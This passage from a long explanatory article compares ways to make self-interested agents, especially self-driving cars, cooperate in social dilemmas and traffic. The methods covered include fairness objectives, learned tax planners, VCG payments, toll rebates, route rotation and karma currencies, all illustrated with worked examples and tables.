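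The best angle was between the two extremes. Making room did not slow traffic overall, and both self-driving and human-driven vehicles traveled farther on average than they did with selfish cars. However, the reward included a bonus for a successful merge, which Toghi and colleagues say dominated the training. The experiment shows that cars can learn to coordinate when their designer rewards a particular helpful result. It is weaker evidence that a general concern for other drivers would produce the same behavior.

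### Preferences for fairness

A total can be high even if some agents get nothing. Xu and colleagues replace the sum of payoffs with a sum of logarithms, an objective called proportional fairness. Each agent maximizes

log(own payoff) + α × Σ log(payoff of each other agent),

where α is the weight on others. With logarithms, doubling a payoff from 10 to 20 counts as much as doubling one from 100 to 200, so a point matters more to an agent that has little.

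In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers the weight needed for cooperation. Logarithms require positive payoffs, so suppose every payoff is one point higher. Defecting against a cooperator then raises the defector's payoff from 4 to 6 and cuts the cooperator's from 4 to 1. Cooperation is stable when α is at least log(6/4)/log(4/1), or about 0.29, compared with 2/3 for ordinary payoffs. But adding a constant to every payoff changes the threshold, even though the players still face the same choices. Adding another 10 points raises it to 0.55.

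The starting point also matters in traffic, where a designer has to turn travel times into positive payoffs. In the ten-driver example, the payoff could be the minutes a driver saves compared with a slow trip. If the slow trip takes 20 minutes, proportional fairness puts five drivers on the narrow road, which is the social optimum. If the slow trip takes 11 minutes, proportional fairness puts seven there, which raises the total from 75 driver-minutes to 79 but lets more people benefit from the faster road.

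In Cleanup, fairness also increased the total. With α = 1, seven agents collected about 120 apples, compared with 40 under the summed objective, and divided them fairly evenly. When Xu and colleagues varied α, α = 0.7 gave the most apples and α = 1 the fewest. They acknowledge that seven agents put too little pressure on the apple supply to create real scarcity. They also have no proof that learning converges, and their better-performing algorithm departs from their theory.

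#### Judging others by one's own experience

The methods above all use other agents' payoffs, which an agent outside a simulation may not be able to observe. Mohamed and colleagues use a four-step method in which agents see the others' observations and actions during training, but not their payoffs.

1. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed and did.
2. It applies this prediction to another agent's observations and actions, which gives the reward it would have received in the other's place.
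3. It keeps a running total for every agent, in which older rewards gradually count for less.
4. It uses these totals in a social preference, which changes either its reward or the way it updates its policy.

One preference in the study was benevolence, which gives weight to the other agents' average total earnings. Another was inequity aversion, which penalizes an agent both for being behind others and for being ahead of them. Earnings so far can mislead an inequity-averse agent, because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if apples are about to grow beside it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a look-ahead that estimates how much an agent could still earn from its current position.

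The results for five agents in Cleanup show a trade-off between the total number of apples collected and how evenly they are distributed. The benevolent agents that could see everyone's true rewards collected 1,530 apples, but their two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that relied on their own predictions collected about 12% fewer apples, but each got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

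Those agents also did better than inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards, probably because they used the look-ahead, which the agents with true rewards lacked in the main comparison. When agents could see only the part of the map around them, the look-ahead became unreliable and the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating. Benevolent agents that used their predictions in the policy update still did well in Cleanup. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave enough apples for the trees to recover, true rewards led to a higher total, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

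Inequity aversion can also work against the social optimum. In the ten-driver example, with five drivers on each road, a driver on the wide road takes 5 minutes longer than each driver on the narrow road. Switching would save that driver 4 minutes and leave them behind no one. Only a strong aversion to being ahead could prevent the switch, but an aversion that strong would also make drivers leave the narrow road. If drivers compare travel times one day at a time and all have the same penalties for being behind and being ahead, no choice of penalties makes five on each road an equilibrium.

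These preferences need no replay because, like any preference over outcomes, they depend on how others are doing and not on who caused it. They suit situations where an even division matters and agents can observe one another closely, which cars spread across a city usually can't do. Self-reference also assumes that everyone values the same things. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued an apple twice as highly as the others, no method gave those two more apples, whether it used true or predicted rewards.

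### Taxes that a planner learns

In *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a separate learning program, the tax planner, moves rewards between agents. One step works as follows.

1. The planner observes the state of the game, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of a bank that holds unspent taxes.
2. It chooses a tax rate θᵢ for each agent, a share δᵢ of the available money for each agent, and an amount to withdraw from the bank.
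3. Leaving the bank aside, agent i's reward changes from rᵢ to rᵢ − θᵢ × rᵢ + δᵢ × Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ.
4. Each agent updates its policy to increase its own reward after tax.
5. The planner updates its policy to increase the sum of the original rewards, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance over the episode.

In the game Escape Room, an agent that leaves through a door earns 10 points, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. With two agents, the best total is 10 − 1 = 9, but a selfish agent never pulls the lever. The planner has to discover a transfer that makes pulling it worthwhile. If the planner gives 30% of the escaping agent's points to the agent at the lever, the two finish with 7 and 2, and both are better off than if the door had stayed shut.

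The planner learned taxes of this kind. Hua and colleagues report that their agents reached the best total reward with two and three agents, while selfish learners failed completely. Agents that learned to reward each other directly came close, but sometimes stopped cooperating. In Cleanup with five agents, the method outperformed the three alternatives tested. The planner taxed apple picking and rewarded cleaning, and the agents divided the work. One became a full-time cleaner, two picked apples, and two did both.

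The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the best possible total reward minus the total when only that agent departs from the best joint plan. Their reward formula adds this shortfall, which would reward agents for doing harm. Their proof subtracts it, so the plus sign is probably a mistake. Even with the sign corrected, the tax is too low because the agent's own gain offsets part of the loss to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 5. A tax of 1 leaves the defector with 4 points, more than the 3 from cooperating. Deducting the other player's whole loss of 3 would leave the defector with 2.

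The planner learns by searching for any taxes that raise the total, without using this formula, so the algorithm can work where the theory fails. The proofs also ignore interactions between agents, which cause the problem in a social dilemma.

Unlike marginal-cost shaping, a learned tax lets the planner see how agents respond. The planner could discover that moving social cars off a road is useless if selfish drivers take their place, which a replay with fixed routes would not show. But the planner needs to observe everything, and its task grows with the number of agents. For the 414 self-driving cars in Ingolstadt, it would have to set 828 rates at every step. Because the tax is a percentage of the agent's current reward, it also can't immediately charge an agent that does harm without earning anything.

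### Losses that agents learn to share

In 2020, Ian Gemp and colleagues introduced D3C, a method that doesn't use a planner. Each agent starts by minimizing its own loss, then learns to mix other agents' losses into what it minimizes. It adjusts the mixture to reduce an upper bound on the price of anarchy, and it can estimate this bound during learning with little computation. The method improved results for the group and for each agent in several social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a road network where an extra road makes everyone's trip longer.

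A mixture of losses is another form of payoff weighting, and in a large group a mixture that looks generous can imply a low β. Suppose each of the ten drivers puts half the weight on their own travel time and divides the other half equally among the other nine. Each driver then gives every other driver's time one ninth as much weight as their own, so β = 1/9. Nine drivers still use the narrow road, and the total is 91 minutes. β would equal 1 only if the drivers gave all ten travel times equal weight.

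With D3C, a designer does not have to set these weights by hand, but agents have to exchange information about their losses and be willing to change their own objectives. Cars in one company's fleet could do both, but competing companies would have less reason to.

### Payments that make honesty pay

A planner may not know how much a minute matters to each driver, and drivers may lie if they can gain by it. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after three economists, solves this problem with payments. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version. Every agent reports how much it values each possible outcome. The mechanism chooses the outcome a with the highest total reported value, and charges agent i

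pᵢ = max over b of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a),

where vⱼ(b) is the value that agent j reports for outcome b. The first sum is the most the others could have had if agent i's wishes had not counted. The second is what they actually get. The payment is therefore the cost that agent i's participation puts on everyone else, which is the same idea as the removal counterfactual.

Unlike the traffic replays, the mechanism lets the other agents rearrange after it removes one. At the optimum of the ten-driver example, taking one driver off the narrow road and keeping every other route fixed saves the others a total of 4 minutes. The mechanism would also move someone from the wide road into the free space, which saves another minute, so each driver on the narrow road pays the equivalent of 5 minutes. Drivers on the wide road pay nothing. Travel time plus payment is then 10 minutes for all ten drivers,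 so none has a reason to envy another.

Honest reporting is in an agent's interest for the same reason that marginal-cost shaping works at β = 1. An agent's value minus its payment equals everyone's total value minus a term that its own report can't affect. The mechanism maximizes total reported value, so an agent that reports honestly makes the mechanism maximize the agent's own value minus its payment, whatever the others report.

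Suppose two drivers want the only free place on a fast road, which is worth $6 to the first and $4 to the second. The first driver gets it and pays $4, the value the second driver loses. If the second driver claimed it was worth $7, they would win but pay $6 for a place worth $4 to them. This is a second-price auction, a special case of the mechanism. Ng and colleagues also note that honest agents never lose by taking part if no outcome has a negative value for anyone.

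Marginal-cost shaping can't reveal private values in this way, because a programmer decides what a car's reward contains and the formula uses the travel times it receives without checking them. The mechanism also chooses the best outcome directly, so honest agents can't get stuck in a bad equilibrium like the two drivers on their long routes.

These advantages require a lot of computation. For the 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, the mechanism would have to find the best combination of routes once for all vehicles and once more with each vehicle left out, for a total of 1,036 optimizations. Even one is hard on a large network. If the mechanism used a good but suboptimal combination, the argument for honesty would no longer hold, and some drivers might gain by lying. The mechanism is more practical for small decisions, such as who gets a scarce place, than for routing a whole city.

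Ng and colleagues also discuss tradable permits, which let a market set the price of causing harm. In the ten-driver example, an authority could issue five permits for the narrow road. Each would save its holder 5 minutes, so drivers would pay up to what 5 minutes was worth to them, and those who valued their time most would tend to buy the permits. The authority wouldn't need to know the value of anyone's time, as it would to set a toll, but it would still need to know that five was a good number of permits.

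### Directing some of the vehicles

A traffic authority could leave most drivers' incentives unchanged and choose routes for the rest. In *Traffic Optimization for a Mixture of Self-Interested and Compliant Agents*, Sharon, Albert and colleagues calculated how many drivers would have to accept assigned routes for the whole network to reach its optimum.

The calculation starts from the optimal traffic on each road. A selfish driver will stay on a route only if no other route is faster. The calculation therefore finds the routes that are fastest for the driver and also add the least to total travel time, then assigns as many selfish drivers to them as the optimal traffic allows. Everyone else has to follow instructions. In the ten-driver example, five selfish drivers can take the narrow road, and the other five must comply by taking the wide one. Five social drivers are also needed to make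 every equilibrium optimal.

The method uses linear programming, so it is fast enough for large networks. Sharon and colleagues applied it to the six networks used in the comparison of toll errors, where reaching the optimum reduces travel time by 1.8% to 5.1%.

| Network | Road links | Drivers who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 13.0% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 19.7% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 19.8% |
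| Chicago (sketch) | 2,950 | 27.3% |
| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 49.6% |
| Chicago (regional) | 39,018 | 53.3% |

Larger networks generally needed a higher percentage of compliant drivers. Sharon and colleagues suggest that this is because optimal traffic uses more routes in larger networks, but the number of routes acceptable to selfish drivers doesn't grow as much. The percentages are also minimums. They require a specific number of compliant drivers for each origin and destination, so a random 13% of drivers in Sioux Falls would probably not be enough.

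When too few drivers comply to reach the optimum, finding the best routes for the compliant drivers is NP-hard. A planner that accounts for selfish drivers' reactions could still avoid some of the harm that social cars can do. In the three-road example, a planner that foresaw human drivers taking the place of any cars moved off the main road would leave all 500 cars there.

Direct control requires a good model of demand and delays across the whole network, and it requires drivers to accept slower routes. Sharon and colleagues propose paying people to join a scheme that uses tolls to influence their routes. A company that operates self-driving cars could assign the routes, but it might lose passengers to a competitor whose cars arrived sooner.

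### Comparing the methods

In the table, "moves the equilibrium" means that a method can lead agents to a stable outcome that selfish agents would not reach.

| Method | Information needed | Moves the equilibrium? | Guarantee | Does money change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost shaping | Others' costs with and without the agent | Yes, where interests conflict | At β = 1 the optimum is an equilibrium, but there may be worse ones | No |
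| Team reward | The group's total | Yes, as shaping does at β = 1 | Same as shaping at β = 1 | No |
| Fixed weight on others' payoffs | Others' payoffs | Yes, as shaping does at the same β | Same as shaping at the same β | No |
| SA-IGA | Own payoff and the group's average | Yes, if the weights start high enough | Cooperation is stable in the prisoner's dilemma if both weights are high | No |
| Proportional fairness | Everyone's payoffs on a positive scale | Yes | No proof that learning converges | No |
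| Self-referenced preferences | Others' observations and actions | Yes | None | No |
| LOPT | The full state and everyone's actions and rewards | Yes | None when agents affect one another's choices | No, the taxes are reward points |
| D3C | Information about others' losses | Yes | None that agents reach the optimum | No |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Everyone's reported value for every outcome | Yes | Honesty is always a best choice, and honest reports lead to the optimum | Yes |
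| Directing some vehicles | Demand and delay curves for the whole network | Yes, by fixing some drivers' routes | Optimal traffic if enough of the right drivers comply | Possibly, to recruit drivers |

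## Who bears the cost, and what counts as welfare

The average results for Ingolstadt combine self-driving cars with and without the marginal-cost term, but Psarou and colleagues also report the two groups separately. When only the 10% of these cars with the most influence on total travel time had the term, their trips became 0.18% longer than before the self-driving cars arrived. The other 90% kept the selfish reward, and their trips became 4.21% shorter.

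| Cars with the marginal-cost term | Their trips | Selfish cars' trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.74% |
| 10%, picked at random | −3.45% | −3.78% |
| 10%, highest impact | +0.18% | −4.21% |
| 40%, highest impact | −3.30% | −4.10% |
| 50%, highest impact | −3.51% | −4.05% |
| All | −3.79% | – |

The gap in the third row is about 11 seconds per trip, but it probably overstates how much the term slowed those cars. They may have had little to gain under any reward, and Psarou and colleagues do not report how the same cars did with a selfish one. The averages allow a rough estimate if we assume that the other self-driving cars benefited from the change as much as human drivers did, by 0.16 percentage points. The high-impact cars' trips would then have been about 1% shorter with a selfish reward, so the term added roughly 3 seconds per trip.

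The random group avoids this selection problem. Its cars did 0.33 points worse than the selfish ones, a difference of less than a second per trip and under half the standard deviation between runs. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because a selfish car that has finished learning already takes its fastest route. If no other car reacts, changing its reward can only leave its trip the same or make it longer.

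### Why an owner would leave the term out

Suppose all ten cars in the ten-driver example start with a social weight of 1 and take turns on the narrow road, so each averages 7.5 minutes. Then their owners switch to the selfish reward one by one.

| Selfish cars | Selfish car's trip, minutes | Social cars' average trip, minutes | Total driver-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.8 | 75 |
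| 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | 79 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 91 |

The first owner to switch to a selfish car saves 2.5 minutes a day, and the total doesn't change because a social car makes room. Each of the next eight owners also gains by switching. After all nine have switched, even the selfish cars take 9 minutes, which is longer than when everyone was social.

A manufacturer that controls many cars has a stronger reason to limit congestion, because some of the delay falls on its own customers. If two companies had five cars each and minimized their own fleets' travel time, six or seven cars would use the narrow road, for a total travel time of 76 or 79 minutes. But neither company would have a reason to count delays to its rival's cars or to human drivers, who received nearly all the benefit in Ingolstadt.

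Competition can reward a company for making traffic worse. In *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026) simulate companies that earn money in proportion to their number of users. Each day, 200 people choose between driving themselves and joining a fleet, and each vehicle takes one of two identical routes. With q vehicles on a route, a trip takes 5 × (1 + (q/100)²) minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 10-minute trip.

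Suppose a fleet that carries almost everyone sends 60 cars by a fast route and 140 by a slow one, and picks at random each day which route will be fast. The fast trip takes 6.8 minutes and the slow one 14.8, so the average rises to 12.4. People who drive themselves can't tell which route will be fast, so they average 10.8. In the simulation, a minute as a passenger typically bothers people 0.7 times as much as a minute at the wheel. To a typical passenger, the slow trip therefore feels like 10.4 minutes of driving, which is still better than 10.8, so they stay with the fleet, and the company puts its most reluctant customers on the fast route.

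With a single fleet, this kind of routing attracted more users than system-optimal routing did. Results with two competing fleets were mixed. Jamróz and colleagues propose making part of a company's income depend on average travel time across the whole system, which favored routing that was less antisocial in their simulations. A city could enforce this rule more easily than a term inside a company's software, because the city can measure travel times itself.

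### Giving toll revenue back

A marginal-cost toll and a marginal-cost reward can lead the same cars to take the same roads, but they burden users differently. A toll takes money that the authority can return to users, while a reward term makes some users' trips longer and raises no money to compensate them.

In the ten-driver example with continuous traffic, the toll on the narrow road is worth 5 minutes. Travel time plus toll is then 10 minutes for everyone, the same as when all ten took the narrow road without a toll. The drivers gain nothing, and the authority collects tolls worth 25 minutes in total.

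Naroditskiy and Steinberg (2015), in *Maximizing Social Welfare in Congestion Games via Redistribution*, work through the same example on a smaller scale and add an equal rebate. On the scale used here, the rebate is worth 2.5 minutes per person and lowers everyone's cost to 7.5. Drivers on the wide road still have the longer trip, but drivers on the narrow road in effect pay them for it.

The rebate must not depend on the recipient's own choice. If the authority returned each driver's own toll, nobody would have a reason to avoid the narrow road. In small groups, even equal shares weaken the incentive, as happens with the refunds in GTQ-learning. Naroditskiy and Steinberg therefore use a rule by Bailey and Cavallo that gives each of n people 1/n of the revenue the authority would have collected without them.

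This rule returns all the revenue to the ten drivers if they pay Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges. If any one driver were absent, five of the remaining nine would still use the narrow road and pay the equivalent of 5 minutes each, or 25 minutes in total. Each driver therefore receives the equivalent of 25/10 = 2.5 minutes. In other cases some money is left over. For a single road and 20 potential users, the rule guarantees the return of only about 60% of the revenue if delays rise linearly with traffic, and about 40% if they rise with the square of traffic. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as the number of users grows.

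The marginal-cost term raises no money itself, but a company that trains its cars with it could create a similar transfer by charging lower fares on slower routes.

### Taking turns on the slow route

Drivers who often make the same trip can also share the burden without money. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three drivers each take 5 minutes when they act selfishly. At the social optimum, one driver takes 6 minutes and the other two take 3 minutes each. If they take turns taking the longer trip, each averages 4 minutes over three days.

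Such a rotation always exists for drivers with the same origin and destination. A planner can list the Q drivers in order, assign the optimal number of places on the list to each route, and move everyone one place along each day. After Q days, each driver has held every place once, so all have the same average. When the numbers on the routes have a common divisor, drivers can move that many places at a time. With five drivers on each of two roads, the cycle takes two days.

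Hoffmann and colleagues calculated cycles for 2,078 origin–destination pairs in Barcelona. The median was 11 days, but 5% lasted more than 90 days and the longest took 777. A simpler rule gives the fastest route each day to whoever has lost the most time so far. It doesn't always make the averages exactly equal, but only about 7% of the initial inequality remained after ten days.

Rotation can't help people whose group as a whole loses. The social optimum reduced total travel time in Barcelona by 2% to 3%, but the average trip became longer for 17.5% of origin-destination pairs. Rotation also needs enough people making the same trip, and few vehicles in the Ingolstadt and Provins simulations share both an origin and a destination. A car that has a high impact because of where and when it travels may have no other car to rotate with.

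Drivers may also be tempted to cheat. In the ten-driver example, a driver whose turn it is to take the wide road could take the narrow one and arrive in 6 minutes instead of 10. Hoffmann and colleagues mention expulsion as a possible penalty but consider it optional, since drivers do better in the rotation than in the selfish equilibrium. But a driver tempted to cheat compares following the rotation with breaking it while everyone else still follows it. An expelled driver could take the narrow road every day in 5 or 6 minutes, instead of averaging 7.5. Expulsion therefore deters cheating only if it also keeps the driver off the narrow road or if the rotation would collapse.

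### Karma

Rotation ignores how much a driver's time matters on a particular day, so someone might get the slow route on the morning of a job interview. Karma schemes address this with points that people can't buy or sell. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes the simplest version as large-scale turn-taking, in which people gain points when they give way and lose them when they go first. Bidding these points lets them choose when to use their turn.

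For example, suppose several cars have 9 points each. Two of them meet at a junction, and the one in a hurry bids 6 while the other bids 2. The higher bidder goes first and gives up 6 points. The system then divides the winning bids from all junctions equally among the cars. If each share is 3 points, the first car has 6 left and the second has 12, so the second can bid more when its own passenger is in a hurry.

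Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* with 400 people recruited online. They played 50 rounds in random pairs within groups of 20. In each round, players privately learned how many points a win was worth, then bid karma. About 90% scored higher than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding actively. The gains fell short of the theoretical prediction, mainly because people bid too much when little was at stake. Fixed turn-taking would do no better on average than random allocation, because it also ignores urgency. The experiment is therefore evidence that bidding improves on turn-taking, although the players were competing for points in a game, not road space. US food banks already use a similar currency to bid for donated food.

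*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) simulated a bottleneck where 9,000 commuters bid karma, and the highest bidders could use a fast lane with no queue. In one case, a fifth of the commuters had high incomes and valued a minute six times as highly as the rest did. When the fast lane had a toll instead, only high-income drivers used it. They never queued, while low-income drivers queued for 37 minutes on average, as long as with no policy. Under karma, both groups queued for about 30 minutes, and total congestion was the same as with the toll.

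The comparison is somewhat unfair to tolls because the simulated authority doesn't return the revenue. An equal rebate would give low-income drivers some of the benefit, although they would still do all the queuing.

Karma has its own design problems. In a variant of the simulation, a few commuters traveled when nobody else wanted the fast lane. They never had to spend points and gradually collected nearly all of them, until the researchers capped each commuter's balance. Hoffmann and colleagues also note that karma reaches the social optimum only if its designers set the auction rules well. *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies* (2020) targets the social optimum directly, with a currency that drivers earn and spend only by traveling. Bidding before every trip is also a chore, and Psarou is now studying software agents that learn to bid for routes.

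### Whose minutes count

In all these schemes, the social optimum usually means the lowest total travel time, which counts every minute equally. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He et al., 2025) examines when it makes sense to add up costs this way.

One weakness of the price of anarchy is that it can fall even when selfishness wastes just as much time. In the ten-driver example, the ratio is 100/75, or about 1.33. If everyone first had to drive along the same 20-minute access road, the ratio would fall to 300/275, or about 1.09, even though the drivers would make the same choices and selfishness would still waste 25 minutes in total.

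Shilov and colleagues therefore measure each person's savings against the highest cost they would accept before staying at home. If that limit is 20 minutes, the ten drivers save a total of 125 minutes at the optimum and 100 in the worst equilibrium, a ratio of 1.25. The access road raises both the trip time and the limit by 20 minutes, so the ratio stays the same. But the planner now has to know the limit, because the ratio depends on it. If the limit were 15 minutes instead of 20, the ratio would be 1.5.

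The next step is to combine different people's savings. Adding them requires a unit that means the same for everyone. If each person's scale is arbitrary, doubling one person's numbers can change which outcome has the highest sum, although nothing real has changed. Multiplying the savings avoids this, because doubling one person's numbers doubles every outcome's product and keeps the outcomes in the same order. A planner who cares mainly about inequality could instead maximize the smallest saving.

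In Shilov and colleagues' example with two travelers, whether a toll helped depended on the measure of welfare. The toll raised the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086 when welfare was the sum of the travelers' savings, but lowered it from 1.134 to 1.057 when welfare was the product. The toll made no difference to the traveler with the smaller saving.

The choice also changes the marginal cost. Suppose a self-driving car has two equally fast routes, a north route that delays Anna by 4 minutes and a south route that delays Ben by 6. Anna values a minute three times as highly as Ben does. Without the car, Anna's trip would be 40 minutes below her limit and Ben's 20 minutes below his.

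| What the marginal cost measures | North route | South route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of delay | 4 | 6 | North |
| Minutes times the value of a minute | 12 | 6 | South |
| Share of the driver's saving lost, for the product | 10% | 30% | North |
| Delay to Ben, who saves least | 0 | 6 | North |

Anna's higher value of time doesn't affect the product, because it triples both her loss and her saving. That is reasonable if she values every minute more because she is rich, but not if she is late for something important today. In *CARMA*, Elokda and colleagues separate the two cases by dividing a person's current value of time by that person's long-term average. If Anna's value is always 3, her weight is 1 and the north route is better. If it is usually about 1 but is 3 today, her weight is about 3 and the car should go south.

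These weights would be easy to add to marginal-cost shaping. The replays already measure the delay to each driver, so a programmer can multiply each delay by that driver's weight without running more simulations. If the car's own travel time is also multiplied by its passenger's weight, the argument for β = 1 still holds, and the combination of routes with the lowest weighted total travel time is an equilibrium. Counting only the worst-off person would be less useful for learning, because most cars in a city never delay that person and would have a marginal cost of zero.

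Finding out what the weights should be is harder. If passengers could declare their urgency in an app, they would have a reason to say they were always in a hurry. Karma discourages this because anyone who bids high today has fewer points left for tomorrow.
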